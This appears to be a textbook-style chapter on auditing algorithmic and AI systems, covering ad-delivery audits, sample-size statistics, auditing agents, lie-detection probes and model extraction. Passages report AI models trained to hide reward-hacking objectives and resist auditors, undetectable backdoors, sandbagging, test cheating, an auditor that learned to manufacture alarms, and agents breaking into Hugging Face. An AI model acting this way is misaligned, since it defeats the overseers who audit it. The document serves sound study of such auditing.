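Feeds and prices depend on a user's history and location, so the auditor can't test them by filling in a form. The auditor can instead run automated accounts that imitate users, often called sock puppets. The auditor gives them identical settings, makes them behave differently in one respect and compares what they receive. In 2015 Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson ran 43 copies of Uber's passenger app at points across San Francisco and Manhattan to measure how its surge prices rose and fell. Accounts take time and sometimes phone numbers or devices, and the platform may detect and close them. Scripts also don't behave quite like people. Diakopoulos thinks data donated by real users gives a more realistic picture of a feed than data from simulated users.

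Scraping, the automatic collection of published pages, is cheaper. It can record the lender's advertised interest rates every day for a year. But the auditor doesn't control the inputs, so a change in rates could have many causes. The lender's refusals also never appear on a public page.

An auditor can also supply inputs as a paying customer. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to learn whether the platform itself decided who saw which job and housing ads. They targeted the same audience with each ad and ran the ads they were comparing at the same time, so that differences in who was online could not explain the results. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one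 that was 75% Black.

Facebook reported the gender of the people an ad reached but not their race, so the researchers used location as a proxy for race. From North Carolina's voter records, which list race, they selected white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, and uploaded both groups as a single audience. They could then infer the racial split from Facebook's report of the regions the ad reached. They also prepared an audience with the regions swapped, to separate the effect of race from that of place. About 10% of the ads reached people outside the chosen regions, whose race remained unknown.

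In another experiment, the researchers made ad images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered ads with stereotypically male and stereotypically female images to different audiences. Viewers could not have caused the difference by reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images itself.

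Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a discrimination case with the US government in 2022 and built a system to even out the delivery of housing ads, which it later extended to job and credit ads. According to the Justice Department, the settlement put the system under court oversight until 27 June 2026. The system did not cover other fields, such as education. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired ads for for-profit colleges with ads for comparable public ones. Meta showed the for-profit ads to relatively more Black users, and the difference was significant in two of three pairs.

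The same group then tested Meta's fix for discrimination in ad delivery. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 experiments, buying the same ad twice in each, for $20 over 24 hours each time. They declared one copy a housing ad, which switched the fix on, and left the other undeclared. This broke no rule because the ads were really for things like golf and hair products.

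The settlement measures unevenness by variance, which is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the ad's views and its expected share. If men and women are each expected to get 50% of the views but get 40% and 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. For race, the variance exceeded 10% in all 18 experiments without the system and fell below 10% in all 18 with it. When the researchers declared the hair ad as a job or credit ad instead, the variance stayed above 10%.

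The housing result makes Meta look a little better than it should. The researchers could not see the expected shares, so they estimated them by averaging the ads with the system switched on, and those ads will tend to lie close to their own average. The shortfall for credit ads is more striking, because even the share of Black viewers was visibly closer to the result without the system. With the system on, ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more.

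### Records from the people affected

Some decisions leave no public trace, but the people they affect may have a right to the records. Under UK and EU data-protection laws, anyone can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used these requests to audit how Uber pays its drivers in the UK. In 2023 Uber had introduced dynamic pricing there, setting the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers no longer saw the fare, so they could not calculate Uber's share.

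Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, made the requests on behalf of 258 drivers. Uber returned 40 to 45 files for each driver, which together covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. The files included fares but no trip numbers, so the researchers matched fares to payments by their timestamps.

Drivers' average pay, adjusted for inflation and counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour. Uber had said its share remained stable at 25%. The mean was 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It took a larger share of expensive trips, so its revenue per driving hour after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70.

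The researchers also trained models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on 2022 trips did worse on 2023 trips than guessing the average. One trained on 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in 2024 pay, so pay had become predictable again, but by different rules that drivers would have to learn.

An outsider with test accounts could not have obtained these figures. But the records don't show what would have happened without dynamic pricing. Demand and the number of drivers changed in the same period, and Binns and colleagues say they can't separate the causes. One field in Uber's files stopped recording the passenger's fare in February 2022, which leaves a year's gap just before dynamic pricing began. The drivers had also volunteered, perhaps because they were unhappy, so they may not be typical. An auditor who collected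 files from the lender's applicants would have the same difficulty, since people who got a loan have little reason to ask for their records.

### Probing a language model

If the lender replaced its formula with a language model that reads letters from applicants, the auditor could no longer list the possible inputs. Auditors usually respond by sending the same request in many wordings and checking that the finding doesn't depend on one of them. The evidence on how much wording matters is mixed. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 prompt templates, while Vohra and Ravikiran saw no effect from two paraphrases. At first, rewording seemed to turn their ratings against Black applicants by 0.32 points, but they then noticed that the groups had received different applications. On the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

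Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the auditor should send each application several times. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but some services give varying answers even when it is set to zero. Suppose identical copies of an application get different decisions in 5% of pairs. Noise could then account for 50 of the 60 split pairs in the lender's test. But noise should divide those pairs about equally between the groups, so it would not by itself keep producing a split like 40 to 20.

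Auditors search adaptively for rare failures. A program keeps the prompts that came closest to causing a failure, rewrites them and tries again. This finds problems that thousands of random prompts would miss, but auditors can't use it to estimate how common those problems are, because the program tests only prompts that seem likely to cause failures.

### Auditing agents

Another language model can now do the searching. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is the best-known tool for this. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing what to investigate. An auditor model invents a situation, talks to the target model over many turns and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. The auditor can go back and try a different approach if one fails. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on matters such as deception, and people review the most worrying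 cases.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models, using 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and the company has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), so outsiders now have a tool that the company under test no longer controls.

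Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests it published earlier, but when it used Petri to explore simulated workplaces, it still found concerning behaviour by AI agents. Better results on known tests evidently don't rule out other failures, which is a good argument for generating new scenarios. Findings also depend heavily on the auditing agent. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a rival auditor that works with real coding tools instead of simulated ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused most of the harmful tasks when Petri presented them and none when ANCHOR did.

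Making test inputs realistic remains difficult. In one set of coding scenarios, Anthropic had a judge model pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one from an audit and one real. If the audits were perfect imitations, the judge would pick them about 50% of the time. It picked them 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% after the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code.

Researchers can measure what auditing agents miss by planting hidden behaviours in models and having the agents look for them. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of such models. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that *AuditBench* showed the auditing systems companies use largely fail against models trained to resist discovery.

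Agents can also raise false alarms. When Rosu and Wang rewarded an auditor for alarming transcripts, it learned to manufacture them. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and half of the training targets had no hidden problems. The resulting auditor, built on the small model Claude Haiku, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It rarely flagged models without hidden problems, but its realism score was only 14.0.

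People also rely on AI to read what other AI systems have done. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. METR warned in its report that the AI reader often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that mistakes might remain.

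Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured such mistakes on transcripts that people had already labelled. When set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which a model hid its abilities. Even at these rates, most flags can be wrong if misbehaviour is rare. If a model hides its abilities in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, the auditing model will flag 80 of them along with 495 innocent ones, so only 14% of its flags will be right.

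Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are better at estimating how common a problem is than at catching every case. Even the estimate needs a correction, because the reader flags 5.75% of the transcripts when the true share is 1%. The auditor can recover the true share from the two error rates:

(0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01

The correction is sensitive to small errors when problems are rare. If the false-alarm rate on the new transcripts were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same formula would give 1.7%, and the auditor could not notice the error unless people read a sample of the transcripts.

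## How many queries are needed and what they miss

The precision of the auditor's estimate depends mostly on how many applications from each group are in the sample. The auditor can calculate how many are needed before sending any.

### The lender's sample size

Suppose the auditor draws n past applications at random from each group, sends them through the system and scores each approval as 1 and each refusal as 0. With an approval rate of p, the scores have a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356 for group A and 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484 for group B. The measured gap then has a standard error, its typical distance from the true gap, of

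√((0.2356 + 0.2484) / n) = √(0.484 / n).

In large samples the errors follow a bell curve, and 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 standard errors. This is the normal approximation. For a margin of 2 percentage points, the auditor sets 1.96 × √(0.484 / n) equal to 0.02 and solves for n:

n = 0.484 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 4,650 applications per group.

The auditor doesn't know the approval rates beforehand, so the cautious choice is to assume 50% for both groups. That gives the largest possible variance and raises n to about 4,800.

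The approximation works well for thousands of yes-or-no answers, but less well for small samples and very rare outcomes. An auditor who expects to defend the result in court may want a guarantee that holds for every sample size. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published one in 1963. For any outputs between 0 and 1, the chance that a measured average misses the true one by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). If each group's measured rate is within 1 point of the truth, the gap is within 2. Allowing each group a 2.5% chance of a larger error gives

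n = ln(2 / 0.025) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 21,900 applications per group.

Much of the increase comes from bounding the groups separately, which allows for both errors being at their worst in opposite directions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference requires only about 9,220. That is still twice the figure from the normal approximation, but the guarantee assumes nothing about how the outputs are distributed. Both methods assume that the auditor drew the applications at random.

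The claim about the 5-point tolerance needs a slightly different calculation, because it sets two limits, a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach and a 20% chance of missing a true gap of 8 points. The bell curve's multipliers for these limits are 1.645 and 0.842, and the two gaps are 3 points apart:

n = 0.484 × ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.03)² ≈ 3,330 applications per group.

With that sample, the auditor would report a breach if the measured gap exceeded about 7 points.

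| Aim | Applications per group |
|---|---|
| Estimate the gap to within 6 points | 520 |
| Test the 5-point tolerance against a true gap of 8 points | 3,330 |
| Estimate the gap to within 2 points | 4,650 |
| The same, with Hoeffding's bound on the difference | 9,220 |
| Estimate the gap to within 1 point | 18,600 |
| Estimate the gap to within 2 points, with Hoeffding's bound on each group | 21,900 |

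Halving the margin takes four times as many applications. Random sampling also takes more applications when one group is small. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants, the auditor has to draw about 46,500 applications at random to get 4,650 from B. Sampling each group separately takes fewer, and with a very large sample from A, about 2,390 from B would be enough.

Comparing many groups also takes more data. Eight groups form 28 pairs, so an auditor who tests every pair with a 5% error rate should expect one or two false alarms even if the model treats all eight groups alike. To limit false alarms, the auditor can divide the 5% among the 28 pairs, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.12 and the required sample from 4,650 to about 11,800 per group.

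### Rare failures

Suppose the lender's system mixes up two applicants' files with probability p on each random query. The chance that n queries all miss this failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An auditor who sends 30,000 random queries and sees no failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would still fail about 100 times a day. A single failure among the 30,000 queries would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

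The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. Hall and Thompson's best AI readers missed about 20% of the transcripts in which a model hid its abilities. If a reader like that flagged none of 30,000 transcripts, the result would only support an upper limit of 1 in 8,000 on the failure rate.

A low average rate can also hide a failure that always affects the same people, or one that an attacker can trigger at will. If one village supplies 1 in 50,000 applicants and the system rejects all of them because it can't read their postcode, the auditor will probably never notice. An adaptive search is more likely to find both kinds of failure, but the rule of three doesn't apply to its results.

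### Stopping early

All these formulas require the auditor to fix the sample size in advance. An auditor who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look significant will raise too many false alarms. With ten evenly spaced checks, each at the usual 5% level, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that the auditor can stop at any time. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets that the model treats the groups differently. In each round, the auditor submits one application from each group, and the gambler's money changes by a factor of

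1 + λ(a − b),

where a and b are 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The stake λ has to be set before the answers arrive. With λ = 0.25, the gambler gains 25% if the lender approves only the applicant from A, loses 25% if it approves only the one from B, and otherwise breaks even.

If the approval rates are equal, the bets are fair and the gambler's money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches €20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville. The auditor can therefore check the total after every pair and report a difference once it reaches €20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole audit. A formula adjusts the stake based on the results so far, and a negative stake is a bet that the model favours B.

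The method can also allow for a tolerance of 5 points if the auditor replaces a − b with a − b − 0.05 and permits only positive stakes. The gambler then profits on average only if A's advantage exceeds 5 points. With a true gap of 8 points and the best possible stake, reaching €20 takes about 3,200 pairs on average, hardly fewer than the fixed test needs. If the rates were 62% and 47%, it would take about 300. A real auditor would need somewhat more pairs because they have to learn the best stake during the test.

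Chugg and colleagues extended the test to models that change during the audit and to data gathered for another purpose. They tried it on credit-default, census and insurance data. But the test can't certify compliance. If the lender is within the tolerance, the gambler never wins, and the auditor has to decide when to stop.

### Choosing better queries

An auditor can also use earlier answers to choose more informative queries. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) began the theoretical study of this approach for the demographic parity gap. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models that score text. The adapted method trains two small imitations of the hidden model. Both must roughly match every answer received so far, but one makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other as small as possible. The true gap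 should lie between the two. The auditor then queries the inputs on which the imitations disagree most, retrains them and repeats until the range between the two gaps is narrow enough.

Hartmann and colleagues measured a gap in ranking quality instead of approval rates. For each group they calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased, the adaptive method reached an average error of 0.02 after 144 queries, while random sampling balanced across groups took 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that they used to infer professions from biographies, the numbers were 340 and 1,748. The advantage shrank when they allowed an error of 0.05, with 148 queries against 212.

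The researchers could tell when the error had fallen to 0.02 because they knew the true gap. An auditor would have to rely on the range between the two imitations, which could miss the true gap if neither resembles the hidden model. The method also needs numerical scores and a pool of cases with correct labels. A lender's auditor couldn't use it in this form if they received only approvals and refusals and had no record of who would have repaid.

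Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, look for a compromise between counting outcomes, which doesn't show where a gap between groups comes from, and rebuilding the whole model, which would expose the owner's secrets. The auditor uses queries that compare members of different groups to find where the model treats them differently. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to 1/error, whereas the number needed for simple counting grows with 1/error². But the bound also depends on how complicated the model's rule might be, which the auditor of a closed model can only assume.

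An auditor who chooses queries cleverly still needs data. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) distinguishes the cases an auditor must collect from the outputs the auditor must evaluate. Let g be the distance between a passing result and a failing one, which is 3 points for the lender. The paper proves that if the cases come from a real population, the auditor generally needs a number of fresh cases proportional to 1/g², no matter how much the provider helps. This is consistent with Hartmann and colleagues' 144 queries, which came from a pool of about 50,000 comments that people had already collected and labelled.

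The provider can take over most of the evaluation, though. This helps if an expert has to judge each output, such as whether a refusal letter gives the real reason. The auditor sends the cases, the provider reports a verdict on each, and the auditor rechecks a small random sample. To shift the average by 3 points, the provider would have to falsify at least 3% of the verdicts. By the rule of three, 100 random checks would catch at least one false verdict 95% of the time. Honest experts also disagree, and Couteau and colleagues give a version of this method that still works if the auditor's and provider's scores differ on average by less than half of g.

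If a public program generates the cases, the auditor needs only about 1/g of them, but the result then describes an artificial population.

### The wrong population

More queries don't help if the applications misrepresent the real applicants. Take the version of the lender that approves 72% of higher-income applicants and 42% of lower-income ones, where two-fifths of group B have higher incomes. If the auditor invents the test applications and gives half of group B higher incomes, B's measured approval rate rises from 54% to 57%, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 5, and the lender passes. With 4,650 applications per group, the auditor would report a gap of 5 points, give or take 2, and a larger sample would narrow that margin without correcting the error.

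*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) calls this population bias. It measures the mismatch between two populations as the largest difference in any event's probability between them, and proves that if this difference is α, the error in the measured gap can be as large as α.

They then tested how serious the problem is with ordinary data. They trained a model on California census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model's true gap between men and women was 0.01, but measuring it with residents of other states gave an average error of about 0.13. Under a tolerance of 0.2, which they derived from the four-fifths rule, data from any of six states, including Utah and Nebraska, would have led to the wrong verdict. A real auditor would probably know if the data came from a different state, but may not know how the lender's applicants differ from the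 general public.

Under P2NIA, the provider runs the model on its own records and gives the auditor a disguised copy of the records and results. The disguise satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what the auditor sees. To make the copy, the provider can either generate artificial records with the same statistics or flip some of the values at random. With random flipping, each yes-or-no value stays the same with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, about 27% of the values are flipped.

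The auditor knows the flipping rate and can correct for it, but needs more data to do so. If the lender flipped only its decisions, with ε = 1, the auditor would need about 22,300 records per group instead of 4,650 for the same 2-point margin. The actual scheme also flips the other columns, including group membership, so the auditor needs even more records. The auditor also never queries the model, so it has to trust the provider to run the right model on a fair selection of records.

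*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a way to widen the sample without the provider's records. Several auditors, each with cases from a different part of the population, query the model separately and share only their totals. A regulator, a consumer group and a migrants' charity could audit the lender this way, although they would still have to weight their totals to match the real mix of applicants.

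### When access to internals helps

All of these methods work from the model's outputs. To find out what an auditor gains from more access, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing tasks. They varied the amount of data, the probe's size and how much of the audited model it had access to. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the output. Higher levels added the score behind the output and then the hidden layers, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output.

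The first task used 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data with five inputs, and the probe estimated each classifier's fairness gap. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so a hidden layer can't add much information about it. But the probes used only 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Even with 100 queries, simple counting would have a margin of error of about 19 points on the lender's gap, so the experiment covers much smaller audits than a regulator would run.

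Outputs can also be enough to show an auditor what a model does. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra small networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients. Some of the networks contained a planted relationship, such as one involving a laboratory value. When Astra could run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs and did as well with predictions alone as with the weights. When it had to read the weights as text without a calculator, it became unreliable on a network of 3,457 weights.

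Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, then used models trained on data from a real stroke trial. They planted one flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in each of 24 models and mixed these with eight clean ones. Using only the models' predictions, Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect.

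Astra also reported many trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of these described small steps in the model's predictions, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. Astra reported more problems in clean models than in flawed ones, with averages of 17 and 10. An auditor could use Astra to propose problems and a program to test each one with further queries.

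The conditions were favourable to Astra. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw, and a simple script written by people who knew them found all 24. Astra also received exact risk scores for as many invented patients as it could fit into its calculations. A lender's model would be harder to describe if it returned only approvals and refusals, a few thousand at a time.

Access made more difference in Goyal and colleagues' second task, which was to detect substituted answers. They trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer. When asked about one input, the developer returned the model's response to a similar input that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The AUROC for this task is the chance that the probe scores a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. When the probe had only the decision, the AUROC stayed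 at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data the probe had. An auditor who doesn't already know what the model should have answered can't tell from an approval alone whether it belongs to this applicant or another.

Adding the score and all the hidden layers raised the average AUROC to about 0.69, which would still leave many substitutions undetected. Substitutions are easier to detect when the developer cheats less carefully. When the researchers picked the nearest input with the opposite decision without matching the confidence, the score alone exposed almost every substitution.

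In the third task, probes had to detect lies told by real language models, four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, under a hidden instruction to deceive. With 3,000 labelled transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes scored an average AUROC of 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, 0.98. Adding one layer therefore helped slightly more than increasing the data thirtyfold, though further layers added almost nothing.

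These scores are for the kind of lie the researchers trained the probes on. They also tested the probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. On these, the average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise a model that is following an instruction to deceive, and an auditor can't expect to find such an instruction in a deployed system.

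Goyal and colleagues warn that their curves may not apply to other audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny artificial classifiers, and the researchers trained the probes for those tasks on over a thousand other models whose true gaps or substituted answers they already knew. The lender's regulator has only one model and no such collection to train probes on.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Finding a problem is harder when the auditor doesn't know what kind to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to *AuditBench*, three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues note that the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the fourth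 could only query the model through its programming interface. This suggests that access helps, but one team's failure could reflect its skill as much as its access, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data helped more.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the investigation. It contains 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to them. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was correct.

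The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It had another AI write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that read the model's internal activations helped on some easier models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. The average success rate across all tools was only 22.2% on the models hardest to audit.

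The agent often had a clue and failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the known tests. A tool that reads the model's internals found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have followed the clue, so these results may understate the value of access to internals. The agent also had no access to the training data, unlike the successful teams in 2025. The best black-box tool requires the ability to have the model continue raw text, which many commercial chatbots don't offer.

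Some planted behaviour can't be found by any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues considered a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company could plant a backdoor, a secret way to alter an application slightly so that the model approves it. Goldwasser's team proved that even a tester who can query both the clean model and the backdoored one may be unable to find an input on which they differ in any realistic amount of time. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. For certain kinds of model, the team also proved that examining the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor.

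The theorem doesn't undermine the estimate of the lender's gap. Random applications will practically never trigger such a backdoor, so it can't noticeably change the approval rates unless many applicants know the secret. But no amount of testing could rule out that someone can buy an approval. For that, the regulator would need evidence about how the company trained the model. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary errors, because nobody has used cryptography to hide them.

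## Reconstructing a model from its answers or its software

The approval rates show how the lender's system treats each group but not the rule it follows. To find the rule, an auditor can try to reverse-engineer the model from its answers or its software, where the law and the contract allow it.

### Solving for the weights

Suppose the lender's model has only two inputs and returns its exact score:

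score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Rearranging the formula isolates the sum:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The left side is the log-odds of the score. Each query therefore gives the auditor one linear equation, and three queries are enough to solve for the three unknowns.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₁ = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 |
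| (0, 1) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₂ = 1 + 1 = 2 |

The auditor can now compute any applicant's score without sending another query. A fourth query at (1, 1) can check the formula, which predicts 0.8176. Any other answer would mean that the model doesn't have this form.

A logistic model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to recover it, as *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) explains. This equation-solving method comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), in which Florian Tramèr and colleagues used it on models hosted by Amazon. It doesn't work on decision trees, so they used a different method to copy trees hosted by another service, BigML. If the lender's model were logistic and had 20 inputs, 21 exact scores would reveal all of it. The auditor would still need records of real applicants to calculate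 the gap between the groups, but could run them through the copy.

Few lenders would make reconstruction this easy. Many would round the scores, for example. With rounding to two decimals, a score of 0.73 could mean log-odds anywhere from 0.97 to 1.02, which hardly matters, but a score of 0.99 could mean anything from 4.18 to 5.29. The auditor should therefore choose applicants with mid-range scores, or send extra queries and fit the best line through the answers.

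If the lender returns only approvals and refusals, the auditor has to search for the points where the decision changes. With a threshold of 0.60, the model above starts to approve at x₁ = 2.81 when x₂ is 0, and at x₂ = 0.70 when x₁ is 0. The auditor can conclude that x₂ counts four times as much as x₁, but can't learn the weights themselves, because a model with weights of 1 and 4 and a suitable intercept would make the same decisions. Tramèr and colleagues also extracted models from labels alone, by training imitations on chosen queries. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), their attacks of this type needed up to 100 times more queries than solving equations.

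Hidden inputs are a worse problem, because they can produce a wrong estimate that looks right. The lender might add a credit-bureau record that the auditor never sees. Suppose the true weight of x₁ is 0.8, but raising x₁ by 1 also raises a hidden input by 1, and that input has a weight of −0.3. All three answers would be the same as in the table, and the auditor would report a weight of 0.5. That figure correctly describes how the applicant's result changes with x₁, but it is not the weight of x₁ in the lender's formula.

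Deep neural networks don't reduce to a short list of equations. In the lender's formula, a given rise in income shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, while in a deep network the shift depends on all the other inputs. Researchers have recovered small networks exactly by changing the inputs very slightly and measuring how the output responds. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* why this fails on commercial language models. The inputs are words, which can't be changed very slightly. The models are also orders of magnitude larger and contain components that the methods can't handle, and their services return scores with limited precision.

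### Surrogate models

An auditor who can't solve for the model can train a surrogate, usually a simpler model, on a few thousand of the lender's decisions and study the surrogate instead. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes this kind of copying, which reproduces a model's behaviour, from recovering internal components such as its weights.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between a copy's accuracy, or whether it does the task as well as the original, and its fidelity, or whether it gives the same outputs. An auditor needs fidelity. A copy that predicted defaults better than the lender's model would be a poor guide to which applicants the lender refuses.

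The usual measure of fidelity is the share of new cases on which the two models agree. If they agree on 950 of 1,000 applications that the surrogate has never seen, agreement is 95%, give or take 1.4 points. That figure needs a baseline, since a surrogate that approved everyone would agree with the lender 58% of the time if the groups were the same size. It also needs a breakdown by group, because disagreements concentrated in one group can distort the gap in approval rates. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants belong to group B and all 50 disagreements concern them. If the surrogate refuses 50 people whom the lender approves, its approval rate for B is 44% instead of the lender's 54%, and the gap is 18 points instead of 8. If it approves 50 people whom the lender refuses, its rate for B is 64% and the gap reverses to 2 points in B's favour.

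Even a surrogate that gets the rates right can be wrong about the reasons. Suppose the lender refuses everyone from certain postcodes and ignores income. In the auditor's records, 95% of applicants either live in one of those postcodes and earn little, or live elsewhere and earn more. A surrogate trained on income alone would learn to refuse low earners. It would match the lender's decisions 95% of the time but be wrong about the reason for every refusal. The auditor could discover this by submitting applications on which the lender and the surrogate would disagree, such as one from a high earner in a refused postcode.

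Building a surrogate of a language model is also difficult because providers try to prevent copying. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of six ways to copy a model from its text answers and ten defences against copying. It also includes two countermeasures, in which the copier paraphrases the protected answers or translates them into another language and back before training on them. A provider that alters its model's answers to spoil a competitor's copy may also spoil an auditor's, and the auditor may not know.

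### What outsiders could learn about COMPAS

An auditor who has only past records can't submit new test cases to find out which of two explanations is right. Researchers had this problem with COMPAS, the program whose scores a judge cited when he sentenced Eric Loomis. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who weren't, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

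The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both claims can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 60% of those rated risky in each group reoffend. In the first group, the program rates 500 people as risky and 500 reoffend overall, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, or 40%. In the second, it rates 250 as risky and 350 reoffend overall, so it wrongly flags 100 of the 650 who don't, or 15%. Whenever two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that flags some people correctly and others incorrectly must differ between the groups in at least one of three measures: the share of flagged people who reoffend, the share of non-reoffenders it flags, and the share of reoffenders it misses.

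That argument concerns only scores and outcomes, so neither side needed the formula. But ProPublica also claimed that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and reoffending. It calculated this by fitting its own formula to the scores, which was in effect a surrogate trained on the few inputs the journalists had.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) object to all reconstructions of this type. They describe COMPAS as based on 137 variables from a questionnaire, though the developer has said that its risk scores use far fewer. Many of the answers, such as those about work, were not in the public data. If the missing answers are related to age, a formula fitted without them will attribute some of their influence to age.

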